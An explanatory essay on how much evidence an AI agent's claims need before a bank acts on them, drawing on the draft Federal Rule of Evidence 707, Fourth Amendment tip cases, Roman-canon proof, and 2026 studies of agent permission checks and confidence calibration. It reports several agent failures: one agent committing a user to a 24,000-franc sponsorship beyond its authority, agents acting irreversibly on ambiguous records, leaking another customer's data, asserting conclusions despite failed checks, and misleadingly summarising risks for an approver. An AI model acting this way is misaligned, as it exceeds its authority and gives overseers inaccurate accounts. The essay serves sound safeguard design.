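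The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For example, parties might read it as permission to do without an expert. Roth, who testified at a hearing, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing the term "machine-generated evidence", which most commentators thought too broad, with "computer-generated conclusions".

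The committee's May 2026 redraft of the rule covers "artificial intelligence" and keeps the four requirements. It also presumes that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances", such as convincing validation tests and independent studies showing a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

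The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works

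The note says that a court should usually exclude an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But it allows an expert to overcome this by describing the system's training and proving a low error rate. In practice, good test results could therefore matter more than an explanation, much as Cheng and Nunn would want.

The redraft would cover an AI statement only if a human witness would need to be an expert to say the same thing. A claim that an intruder has taken over an account would probably be covered, because it is an inference from technical signs, but a statement that someone changed the phone number at 9:02 probably would not, because an ordinary employee could read that in the log. Bellin's proposal would cover both statements if an AI system made them. A log produced by conventional software is safer to rely on than a language model's account of that log,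 which might include an event that never happened.

In the same report, Furman describes a separate draft on deepfakes, meaning convincing fakes made with AI. To force an inquiry into whether a video was fake, a party would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not genuine. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 said they had dealt with a deepfake issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta nevertheless warned in October that such fakes could challenge the courts.

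Instead of sending either draft out for comment in May, the committee decided to consult technical and legal experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October symposium the committee arranged on whether the two rules are needed. LCJ, a group that comments on court rules, wanted participants to discuss whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee scheduled its own meeting for 15 October in Boston.

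Rule 707 is still a draft after that meeting, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Another round of public comment would need approval from the parent committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

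### A hearsay rule for the bank

Without waiting for the committee, a bank could let untested claims support small, temporary actions and require more evidence for larger or longer-lasting ones, as courts do with tips. The table shows one possible version.

| What the agent has | Nearest legal example | Most serious action allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim from an unfamiliar system | The caller in *J.L.* | Log the claim or ask the customer |
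| A bare claim from a model with a good record, or a claim with specific recent events | The informant in *Adams*, the caller in *Navarette* | Hold one payment for a short time |
| A claim whose suspicious part a separate system has confirmed | The letter in *Gates* | Lock the account, with prompt review by a person |
| The underlying records, evidence that the model is reliable for such cases, and the customer's answer or a fair chance to give one | The redraft of Rule 707 | Close the account |

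To report the customer to the police, the agent would need evidence of the fourth kind that she took part in the fraud.

This is more permissive than the bank's first scheme, which required specific facts for every hold. A monitoring model that the bank has used for years is more like the known informant in *Adams* than an anonymous caller, and a hold does little harm if the model is wrong. The bank should still let the hold expire if nobody confirms the claim, since the hold was meant to give the agent time to check.

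Confirmation must concern the suspicious part of the claim. If the model reports that an intruder has changed the customer's phone number, confirming that she has an account and a phone number does not support the report, just as confirming the suspect's plaid shirt in *J.L.* did not support the tip that he had a gun. A second model's agreement also adds little if that model has read only the first model's report. The agent would have to trace each claim to its source and count repetitions of the same claim only once.

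The restriction would apply even to a claim with a very high stated probability. Suppose the model makes 1,000 claims that an account is compromised, each with a stated probability of 99%, and the bank has already held the suspicious payments. On the earlier figures, leaving a compromised account open then costs $50 and wrongly closing an honest one costs $2,000. If 99% of the claims are true, closing all the accounts costs $20,000 and leaving them open costs $49,500, so under the cost formula the bank should close them. But if only 90% are true, closing them costs $200,000 and leaving them open costs $45,000. The bank can't tell from the model's stated probability which situation it is in, because that figure is part of the untested claim. Once the bank has tested the model on similar accounts, it can use the formula.

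The rule is hardest to defend in urgent cases. In *J.L.*, the Court left open whether the police could search someone on an unreliable tip if it alleged a great enough danger, such as a bomb. A bank might face a similar question if it received an untested claim that an intruder was emptying hundreds of accounts at once. It could allow the agent to lock those accounts for a few minutes while a person checked the records. The same urgency would not justify closing the accounts or accusing the customers, because neither would stop the theft any sooner than a lock.

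## The view that agents need fixed evidence requirements, not degrees of proof

A bank could avoid judging the strength of each claim by listing, before any alert arrives, the evidence that every action requires. Software would then check whether each item is present. If one is missing, the agent must take a smaller step, ask a person or stop, and it can't fill the gap with a high probability or a good explanation. For the suspected takeover, the lists might look like this:

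| Action | Evidence required | If anything is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | An alert that names a specific event on the account today | Log the alert |
| Lock the account | A login record of that event from a separate system | Hold the payment |
| Close the account | The login record, the customer's answer from a phone number the bank held before the event, and an employee's approval | Keep the account locked and pass the case to an employee |
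| Report the customer to the police | A record linking the customer to the missing money, the customer's answer, and an employee's approval | Make no report |

A threshold that scales with severity, like Armesto and Kolb's, requires a probability for every case, whereas an auditor can check the file against these lists. The bank still has to decide how much evidence is enough, but it decides once, in advance, and applies the same requirements to every customer.

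### A true claim and an authorised action

A list of required evidence can also cover whether the agent is entitled to act, which is separate from whether a claim is true. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a payment of that size, and stronger evidence about the sponsorship would not have given it that authority.

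*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires different sources for different details of a single payment. In its example, the user wants the money for an invoice to go to account B, but the invoice tells the agent to send it to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can authorise the recipient, even if the supplier really has moved to account C.

Authority can also lapse while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. In a market crisis, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the agent might have to ask for approval before each trade. Shajari tested the scheme only on trading, with a simulated broker.

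### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose an exact rule for the claims behind a request. Someone who tells an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes it for granted that there is only one. Under their look-or-ask standard, the agent may act only if every such claim reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

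- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim holds. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user decided it in favour of the action (by naming the reservation, say) or explicitly authorised the action as it stood.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while it was still possible to undo the action. It might cancel one reservation and then say that a second one matches.

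Similarly, under agency law, an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

A settled claim must hold in every state of the records that could have produced what the agent saw, so a 99% chance that only one reservation exists isn't enough. This strictness can be wasteful. Suppose a bank's lookup returns the wrong customer once in 10,000 closures, a question costs $1 and closing the wrong account costs $2,000. Asking before all 10,000 closures costs $10,000 and prevents one $2,000 mistake. Under the cost formula the agent wouldn't ask, but the look-or-ask standard requires it to, however small the risk.

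Zhao and colleagues tested how often agents act when they should ask. In each of 16 tasks, they asked the agent to take an irreversible action on a record, and they varied what the search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. The table below shows how often the agents acted; its third row includes only 35 of the earlier agents.

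| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often acted on the record they had, even though the search results showed that another existed. They could have opened the second record with one more search. They took the action in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open it, but rarely in the runs where they did. The newest models opened the second record every time the search results included it in their count.

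The second row shows a problem that a better model can't fix. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between one match and two, it will act equally often in both cases before it asks. Telling it to be careful doesn't help it distinguish them. When the search gave a count, a prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorised cut the rate of action from 54% to 9%. But with that prompt, 16 of the 36 agents acted in no more than a quarter of the runs where a single record clearly matched, and only seven became selective.

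False claims by users had mixed effects. When users asked an agent to delete a folder and wrongly said it was empty, most agents noticed the item inside and stopped. But when users wrongly said that only one reservation existed, agents acted in 78% of runs instead of 65%. They seem to have checked claims about the record they were handling but trusted claims about other records.

Most agents did not reliably disclose the other match. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing the action, which made some of them more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted when the search gave a count, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. A bank that let its agent act first and explain later would therefore have to send the explanation automatically.

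### Two customers with the same name

The same problem can lead an agent to change the wrong person's account. Zhao and colleagues took 87 customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match. When the second customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. The earlier agents also revealed the second customer's data to the user in more than 90% of conversations.

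Returning both customers reduced wrong changes to about 5% of conversations or fewer. However, the agents read both profiles to tell the customers apart and still leaked private details in roughly a third of conversations. Hiding the house numbers nearly eliminated wrong changes, but the agents then asked users which street was theirs, naming the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

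The solution was a lookup that returned no account until the user supplied a matching street. Agents using it made no wrong changes and caused no leaks. The design guarantees this when the user is honest and knows the street, so the useful finding is that the check didn't stop agents from finishing their work. They completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The lookup would also let in an intruder who knows the street, and Zhao and colleagues note that a real system would need authentication as well. They did not test claims about ownership or authority.

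### Rules that a separate program enforces

An agent may know the requirements and still ignore them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, therefore give the final say to a separate program. Before any checking starts, the system fixes "evidence routes", which are combinations of yes-or-no checks that suffice for a conclusion. A company might accept a report of a software vulnerability if it has a description and either

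- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a link to a published advisory.

The program records each result and rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete route. If the curator's review is missing, the program directs the agent to the link. It can also run the remaining checks itself if the agent stops early. The agent can't rewrite the requirements after a check fails.

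Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Their main model was Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024. A basic agent reported conclusions that the records didn't support on 13.0% of tasks. An agent given the requirements and its own results did so on 26.7%, partly because it reported conclusions far more often. In 67 cases, that agent reported a conclusion even though its log contained a failed check on every route to it. PRIME reported no unsupported conclusions.

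That zero was also guaranteed, because the researchers scored the answers by the same rules that PRIME enforced and every check returned the true value. The scores for well-supported conclusions are more informative. The agent scored 38.0 out of 100 without enforcement. Refusing unsupported conclusions lowered this to 30.1, because the agent often settled for a weak conclusion. Pointing it to the missing checks raised the score to 45.5, and running those checks automatically raised it to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

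The guarantee depends on the requirements being correct. Khosravi and Huo call a set of rules correct if, for every possible combination of facts, it permits a conclusion exactly when the intended standard does. A bank would therefore have to foresee every combination, including a customer being abroad with a new phone on the day a thief tries her password.

Another test used rules that a language model had drafted from a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results. Applied to 1,999 real trials, the rules led to 70 unsupported conclusions. In 55 of these, the sponsor had filed a type of certification that can extend the deadline, but the drafted rules had omitted it. PRIME enforces rules strictly even when they are faulty, and on 600 of the trials it reached an unsupported conclusion 3.2% of the time when it ran every useful check. An agent that saw the same rules without enforcement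 reached no unsupported conclusions, though it also reached weaker ones.

### One permission check, step by step

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a permission check whose final decision needs no language model. If the bank's agent proposed to close an account, the check would work as follows:

1. The agent fills in fixed fields for its identity, the operation, the account, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time.
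2. The program finds every rule that matches. Each rule says allow, review or deny, and lists the types of evidence it requires.
3. It examines each item of evidence for authority, freshness, a valid signature, real content and contradictions, and rejects any item whose trust score is too low.
4. It looks for an accepted item of each required type. Ten weak documents can't replace one missing approval.
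5. It denies the action if any matching rule says deny. Otherwise it sends the action to a person if a rule says review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows only what remains.
6. It records the decision, the reasons and the version of the rules, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

Step 3 reintroduces degrees of proof. Each document's trust score is compared with a cut-off, 0.76 in the tests, which acts as a standard of proof for that document. The scores differed from the true rates by about 23 percentage points on average, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities.

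Complete documentation isn't always enough to authorise an action. Someone who wants to release new software may have an approved ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change, and the program will still send the request to a person. Proof that the preparations are done doesn't show that anyone accountable has accepted the risk.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, the program gave the right answer 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action, even when the evidence was forged, stale or padded with irrelevant documents. Without the evidence check, it would have wrongly allowed an action in 29% of the cases. However, the answer key followed the same principles as the program.

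People's judgements were a harder test for the program. Two annotators independently labelled 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, but the program sent 30 of those to review. It made no other errors. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the annotators on 97% of the scenarios and also allowed nothing wrongly. On this set, the fixed rules added needless reviews without being any safer than Gemma, but the researchers did not test Gemma on the forged evidence.

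Yan and colleagues try to avoid such needless blocking by training their system on outcomes, so that it treats a refusal as an action with its own drawbacks. In each of four tasks, none of the defences they compared it with beat it on both security and usefulness. But a bank using this system could no longer tell a customer which missing document had stopped her payment.

### Stricter rules for actions nobody can undo

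*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that labels every action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the agent's assessment doesn't clearly follow from the recorded facts, the agent may sometimes carry out a reversible action under observation, but it must refer an irreversible one to a person. The label changes the response only for this kind of doubt. Missing evidence or authority stops reversible and irreversible actions alike. The US Supreme Court gave reversibility a similar role in *Addington*, where the chance to correct a mistaken commitment helped to justify a lower standard of proof.

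Bhadane and colleagues also let approvals go stale, much as probable cause can. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 by itself, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid, but it no longer permits the payment, so the system holds the money until a senior employee reviews the claim.

The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after the agent obtained them. The system held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15. Referrals to people rose from five to 14 of the 43 proposed actions. Two of the four researchers work at the vendor runctrl.ai. All four acknowledge that software can check whether evidence is present, where it came from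 and whether it is consistent, but not whether a professional judgement based on it is right.

### When European courts fixed the proof in advance

Courts in continental Europe relied on fixed evidence requirements for about 500 years. Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, traces them to 1215, when the Church effectively ended trial by ordeal. Ordeals had supposedly left the verdict to God, who could not be wrong. The jurists who devised a replacement wanted human judgement to be equally certain, so they tried to take discretion away from the judge. Their system is called Roman-canon proof because it drew on Roman and church law. For a serious crime, a court could convict only if the accused confessed or two unimpeachable eyewitnesses had seen the act.

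Circumstantial evidence didn't count towards a conviction. Suppose people saw a man running from a murdered man's house, and he had the bloody dagger and the stolen goods on him. If nobody had seen the stabbing and he denied it, the court could not convict him.

This rule worked only against people who committed crimes openly or repented afterwards. In Langbein's account, the courts could do little to find eyewitnesses to a secret crime, but they could get confessions. The law came to permit torture once there was "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. The dagger and the stolen goods were each a quarter proof, so together they were enough to have the man tortured, though not to convict him.

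A confession still had to be voluntary, so the court disregarded what the accused said under torture unless he repeated it at a hearing a day or so later. If he took it back, the court could have him tortured again, so the hearing formally satisfied the rule but gave him almost no protection.

Better safeguards required the examiner to obtain details that no innocent person could know, without suggesting them in his questions, and then verify them. If the accused said he had buried the dagger under an oak tree, someone was supposed to dig there. But examiners gave hints, some innocent suspects knew something about the crime, and some courts made little effort to verify anything. Whether people confessed under torture depended on how much pain they could bear, and some confessed to things they had not done.

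In *Evaluation of Evidence*, Damaška disputes the usual picture of judges applying these rules mechanically. He argues that the rules could stop a judge from imposing death or maiming on someone he believed guilty, but never forced him to impose it if he found the eyewitnesses or the confession unreliable. Judges could also get around the rules less brutally, by imposing milder punishments on weaker evidence. Damaška thinks well-chosen rules of this restraining kind would still be useful today.

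A list of required evidence is therefore less dangerous as a minimum than as a complete test. PRIME and VeriWeave Govern can both use lists as complete tests, because they let a conclusion or an action through once the required items are in place. But even a minimum creates pressure to evade it if legitimate cases can't meet it. A customer who has lost her phone can't answer from it, so an agent that must close her account will have a reason to get around the requirement. The bank would need a second route, such as a visit to a branch, and smaller measures that require less evidence, as the milder punishments did.

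Standards expressed in degrees don't remove this pressure. Langbein compares torture with US plea bargaining, in which prosecutors offer lighter sentences to defendants who confess. He argues that jury trials had become too slow and elaborate for ordinary use, and in some places as many as 99% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas. The formal standard was still proof beyond reasonable doubt, but prosecutors rarely had to meet it.

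### The form of evidence without its substance

An AI agent could also obtain a required item of evidence in a way that makes it worthless. If the bank's agent needs the customer to confirm a takeover, it might write "Reply YES to protect your account", and most people would reply yes whether or not a takeover had happened. The law of torture prohibited this kind of suggestive questioning.

Something similar happened in Zhao and colleagues' retail test. The two newest models made 14 changes to an account after first raising a doubt about whose it was. In ten of these cases, the user's answer to the model's question couldn't have distinguished the two customers. Some simulated users who didn't know their own email address chose one that the agent had listed.

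In another experiment, Khosravi and Huo let a language model judge whether a text met some of the requirements. The agent again reached unsupported conclusions, on 4.6% of 240 tasks, which was no better than the 4.2% for an agent without enforcement. The rate had risen from 1.7% when the agent was told which items it still needed. With this information, it submitted almost twice as many judgements that the program accepted, although a slightly smaller share of them were wrong. The rate apparently rose because the agent had more chances to complete a route by mistake, not because it lowered its standards. When PRIME required a second judgement that agreed with the first, the rate fell to 0.8%.

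These accidents don't show that agents deliberately manufacture evidence. But neither study trained an agent with a reward for completing the list, and the incentive to manufacture evidence would be strongest under that kind of training.

A person's approval can be just as inadequate. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance application with three separate problems, which an agent summarises as "one material issue" before recommending approval. A junior employee approves it based on the summary. The file now contains a human review, but the employee never considered the three problems and lacked the seniority to approve so large a risk. Bhadane and colleagues' system stores facts separately from the agent's statements about them, so the bank could require approvers to see the facts themselves.

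The old safeguards against false confessions suggest further requirements. The agent should ask the customer which payments she made today, without showing her a list of them, and a separate program should compare her answer with the bank's records. The agent should not be able to write or edit any item on its own list of required evidence, although the records it relies on may still be false. For closing an account or reporting a customer, the list should be only a minimum. A missing item should stop the action, and an employee who finds a complete file unconvincing should still be able to refuse.

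## Can the strength of an AI's claim be measured?

A bank that closes an account when a takeover is at least 80% likely needs a way to estimate that likelihood. The monitoring model can produce an estimate, but it may be wrong. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that applying a burden of proof requires a decision-maker to judge its own certainty, and that language models are poor at this. Instead of relying on the model's estimate, the bank can count how often the model's earlier claims turned out to be true.

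### Calibration and separation

A model is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies, so that 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. A calibrated model can still be useless. If intruders take over one account in 1,000, a model that gives every account a 0.1% chance of a takeover is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which accounts were taken over. A model that gives a 60% chance to every account that was taken over and 50% to every other account is badly calibrated, but it separates the two groups perfectly.

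Researchers use different measures for calibration and separation. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The estimates were poorly calibrated. They averaged 62% on the 87 problems that survived an audit, but the model solved only nine (10%). The estimates were still some help in deciding which problems to try first (AUROC 0.71). The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only five of the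 other 70.

An AI's estimates can also be well calibrated but poor at separating good actions from bad ones. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models how likely proposed software repairs were to work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Rescaling the estimates to fit the results cut the calibration error to one percentage point, but the AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. Most of the rescaled estimates must have been close to 35%, which is correct on average but gives almost no help in finding the bad repairs. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models built for automated decisions, where rescaling in some cases flattened scores that carried little information.

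### Long tasks and short ones

Agents are usually overconfident on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models hard research questions and asked for their confidence at every step. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, with and without irrelevant files. The table compares average confidence with results.

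| Task | Model | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Web research, halfway | Five open models | 77% | 31% |
| Web research, at the end | Five open models | 65% | 31% |
| Relevant documents only | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 83% |
| Irrelevant documents added | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 79% |
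| Relevant documents only | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Irrelevant documents added | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 81% |

Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the gaps in the last four rows are probably too large. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success by 13 to 41 percentage points before starting a set of command-line tasks, and the smaller models did worst. One likely cause is the way developers test and train models. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting doubt. They want calibration to become a standard part of benchmark results.

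The timing of the bank's question also matters. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, agents' confidence at the halfway point hardly separated successes from failures (an AUROC of at most 0.60), but at the end the AUROC was 0.85. Agents often switched to another line of search, so their early confidence concerned one they later abandoned. On command-line tasks, where early steps are harder to abandon, halfway confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. A bank's agent mostly looks things up before it acts, so the bank should ask how confident the agent is once it has finished checking.

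Models do much better on short, well-defined questions. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), the calibration error for extracting facts from police reports of car crashes was about 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol and about three for Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports an error of about seven points for three Claude models on short labelling tasks, lower than for the other 16 language models it tested. Although GPT-5.6-sol was better calibrated than Fable on crash reports, a slightly older Fable was better on the financial documents. A bank therefore can't assume that a model calibrated for one job is calibrated for another, and newer models would need their own tests.

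### Inputs the bank did not test

Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting the same text into capital letters lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the calibration error from 17 to 26 points. A correction fitted to the ordinary text reduced the error on the capitalised text to 17 points, while one fitted to the capitalised text reduced it to 12. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that moving a confidence threshold to a new set of questions requires labelled examples from that set.

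Some evidence points the other way. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate program on whole agent runs, including how confidence rises and falls along the way, and reports that the program improves both calibration and separation on new tasks without retraining. A bank could start with such a program, but it would need its own closed cases to check whether the improvement carried over. Thieves also have a reason to produce inputs that the bank has never seen, a problem that ordinary test questions don't present.

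### How strong an alarm has to be

Suppose the monitoring model detects 90% of takeovers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest accounts. If intruders take over one account in 1,000, then among 100,000 accounts the model flags 90 of the 100 stolen ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or 8.3%, are correct.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general rule. For an alarm to be right with probability α when the base rate is π, its likelihood ratio (LR) must satisfy

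LR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

This is Bayes' theorem rearranged. The first bracket is the odds the bank wants to reach, and the second is the odds against a takeover before the alarm. Here the model's likelihood ratio is 90% / 1% = 90. The next table applies the rule to the thresholds that came from the costs of error.

| Action | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | About 1% | 10 |
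| Close the account | 80% | About 4,000 |
| Close the account when the payment is already on hold | 98% | About 40,000 |

One alarm is easily enough to justify a hold but not nearly enough to justify a closure, even though a model that catches 90% of thefts with 1% false alarms sounds very good.

Pollanen derived the rule to examine the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Typically, 2 to 5% of those released are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At a 3% base rate, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and published studies suggest that the tools achieve about 2 to 6. Pollanen calculated 4.3 for one of them, COMPAS, from Florida data, so its label would be right 12% of the time at that base rate. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence that a defendant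 is too dangerous to release. If that means a 75% probability, as judges' average answers suggest, the likelihood ratio would have to be 97. Pollanen offers this comparison only as an analogy.

Judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so the rate among those released may be too low. Pollanen argues that doubling it to 6% would still leave a required ratio of about 16.

Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores can't close the gap if it keeps them in the same order. If the bank turns every score of 96 into 8 and moves its cut-off from 96 to 8, the model flags the same accounts, with the same false alarms. Rescaling is still worth doing, because an agent that reads 96 as 96% will close accounts it should only put on hold. But to get from 8% to 80%, the bank needs better evidence or a stricter cut-off, and a stricter cut-off misses more thefts.

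The base rate can also change while the model stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter trained when 20% of posts were unsafe. If that share rises to 35% and nothing else changes, a post that the filter rates 50% likely to be unsafe is actually about 68% likely to be. In the bank example, if a wave of attacks raised takeovers to one account in 100, the same alarm would be right 48% of the time.

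False alarms may be more common for some customers than for others. Pollanen shows that heavy policing can weaken a risk score, because people who would never commit a violent crime collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors". In his example, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but the risk label is right 64% of the time for the less policed group and 11% for the other. If the bank's model raises false alarms on 10% of honest customers who travel a lot, an alarm about a frequent traveller is right only 0.9% of the time, slightly below the threshold for even a hold.

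### When a second model agrees

Suppose a second model has the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's. Both models flag 81 of the 100 stolen accounts but only about ten of the 99,900 honest ones, so an account that both flag is 89% likely to be stolen. If the second model repeats the first model's alarms, the probability is still 8.3%.

Real models fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

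p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. The table puts these figures into the bank example, assuming that the models' successful detections are independent.

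| Second alarm | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Repeats the first | 8.3% |
| Errors correlated at 0.36 | 18% |
| Errors correlated at 0.26 | 23% |
| Errors correlated at 0.05 | 58% |
| Independent errors | 89% |

Even a small correlation between the models' errors makes shared false alarms much more common, because independent models would almost never raise the same one. Using a second model from another developer helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family.

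Nobody measured these figures on bank fraud, so the correlation between the bank's own models could differ, but other tests also find shared errors. Sánchez's six agents came from six companies, and the correlation between their results was 0.43, or 0.21 after he corrected some of the grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Requiring both models to be highly confident may not help either, because in a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

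A larger panel adds less than its size suggests. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once, so a bank can't safely work out the risk for a large panel from pairs of models.

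Instructions have some effect on how often models are right when they agree. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the result of a repair before anyone attempted it, all three agreed on 87% of tasks and were right in only 13% of those cases. When they told the models to look for bugs in a finished repair, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank could ask both models whether an intruder made a login and, separately, whether the owner made it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. The method misses consistent errors, such as when the owner logged in but both models answer yes for the intruder and no for the owner.

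A different kind of evidence would probably help more than another model reading the same data. Suppose the bank calls the customer on a number it already held. If 95% of real victims say they did not make the payment, and one honest customer in 1,000 says so by mistake, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 950. If errors in the call are independent of the model's errors, the alarm and the denial together make a takeover about 99% likely, which is enough to close the account even with the payment on hold.

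### Which actions have enough data

The bank can base its rules for holds on measured probabilities because it places many holds and usually learns within days whether the customer made the payment. The estimate can also be rough. With a likelihood ratio of 90, takeovers could become nine times rarer before a hold stopped being worthwhile.

Closures need much more data, because the bank has to show that mistakes are rare. The 98% threshold requires a given combination of evidence to be wrong less than 2.4% of the time, and to be 95% confident of that, the bank would need about 125 consecutive cases without an error. A large bank could collect these for a common combination, such as an alarm followed by a customer's denial, but would have to keep checking as thieves changed their methods. For unusual combinations, a fixed list of required evidence is safer than an untested probability.

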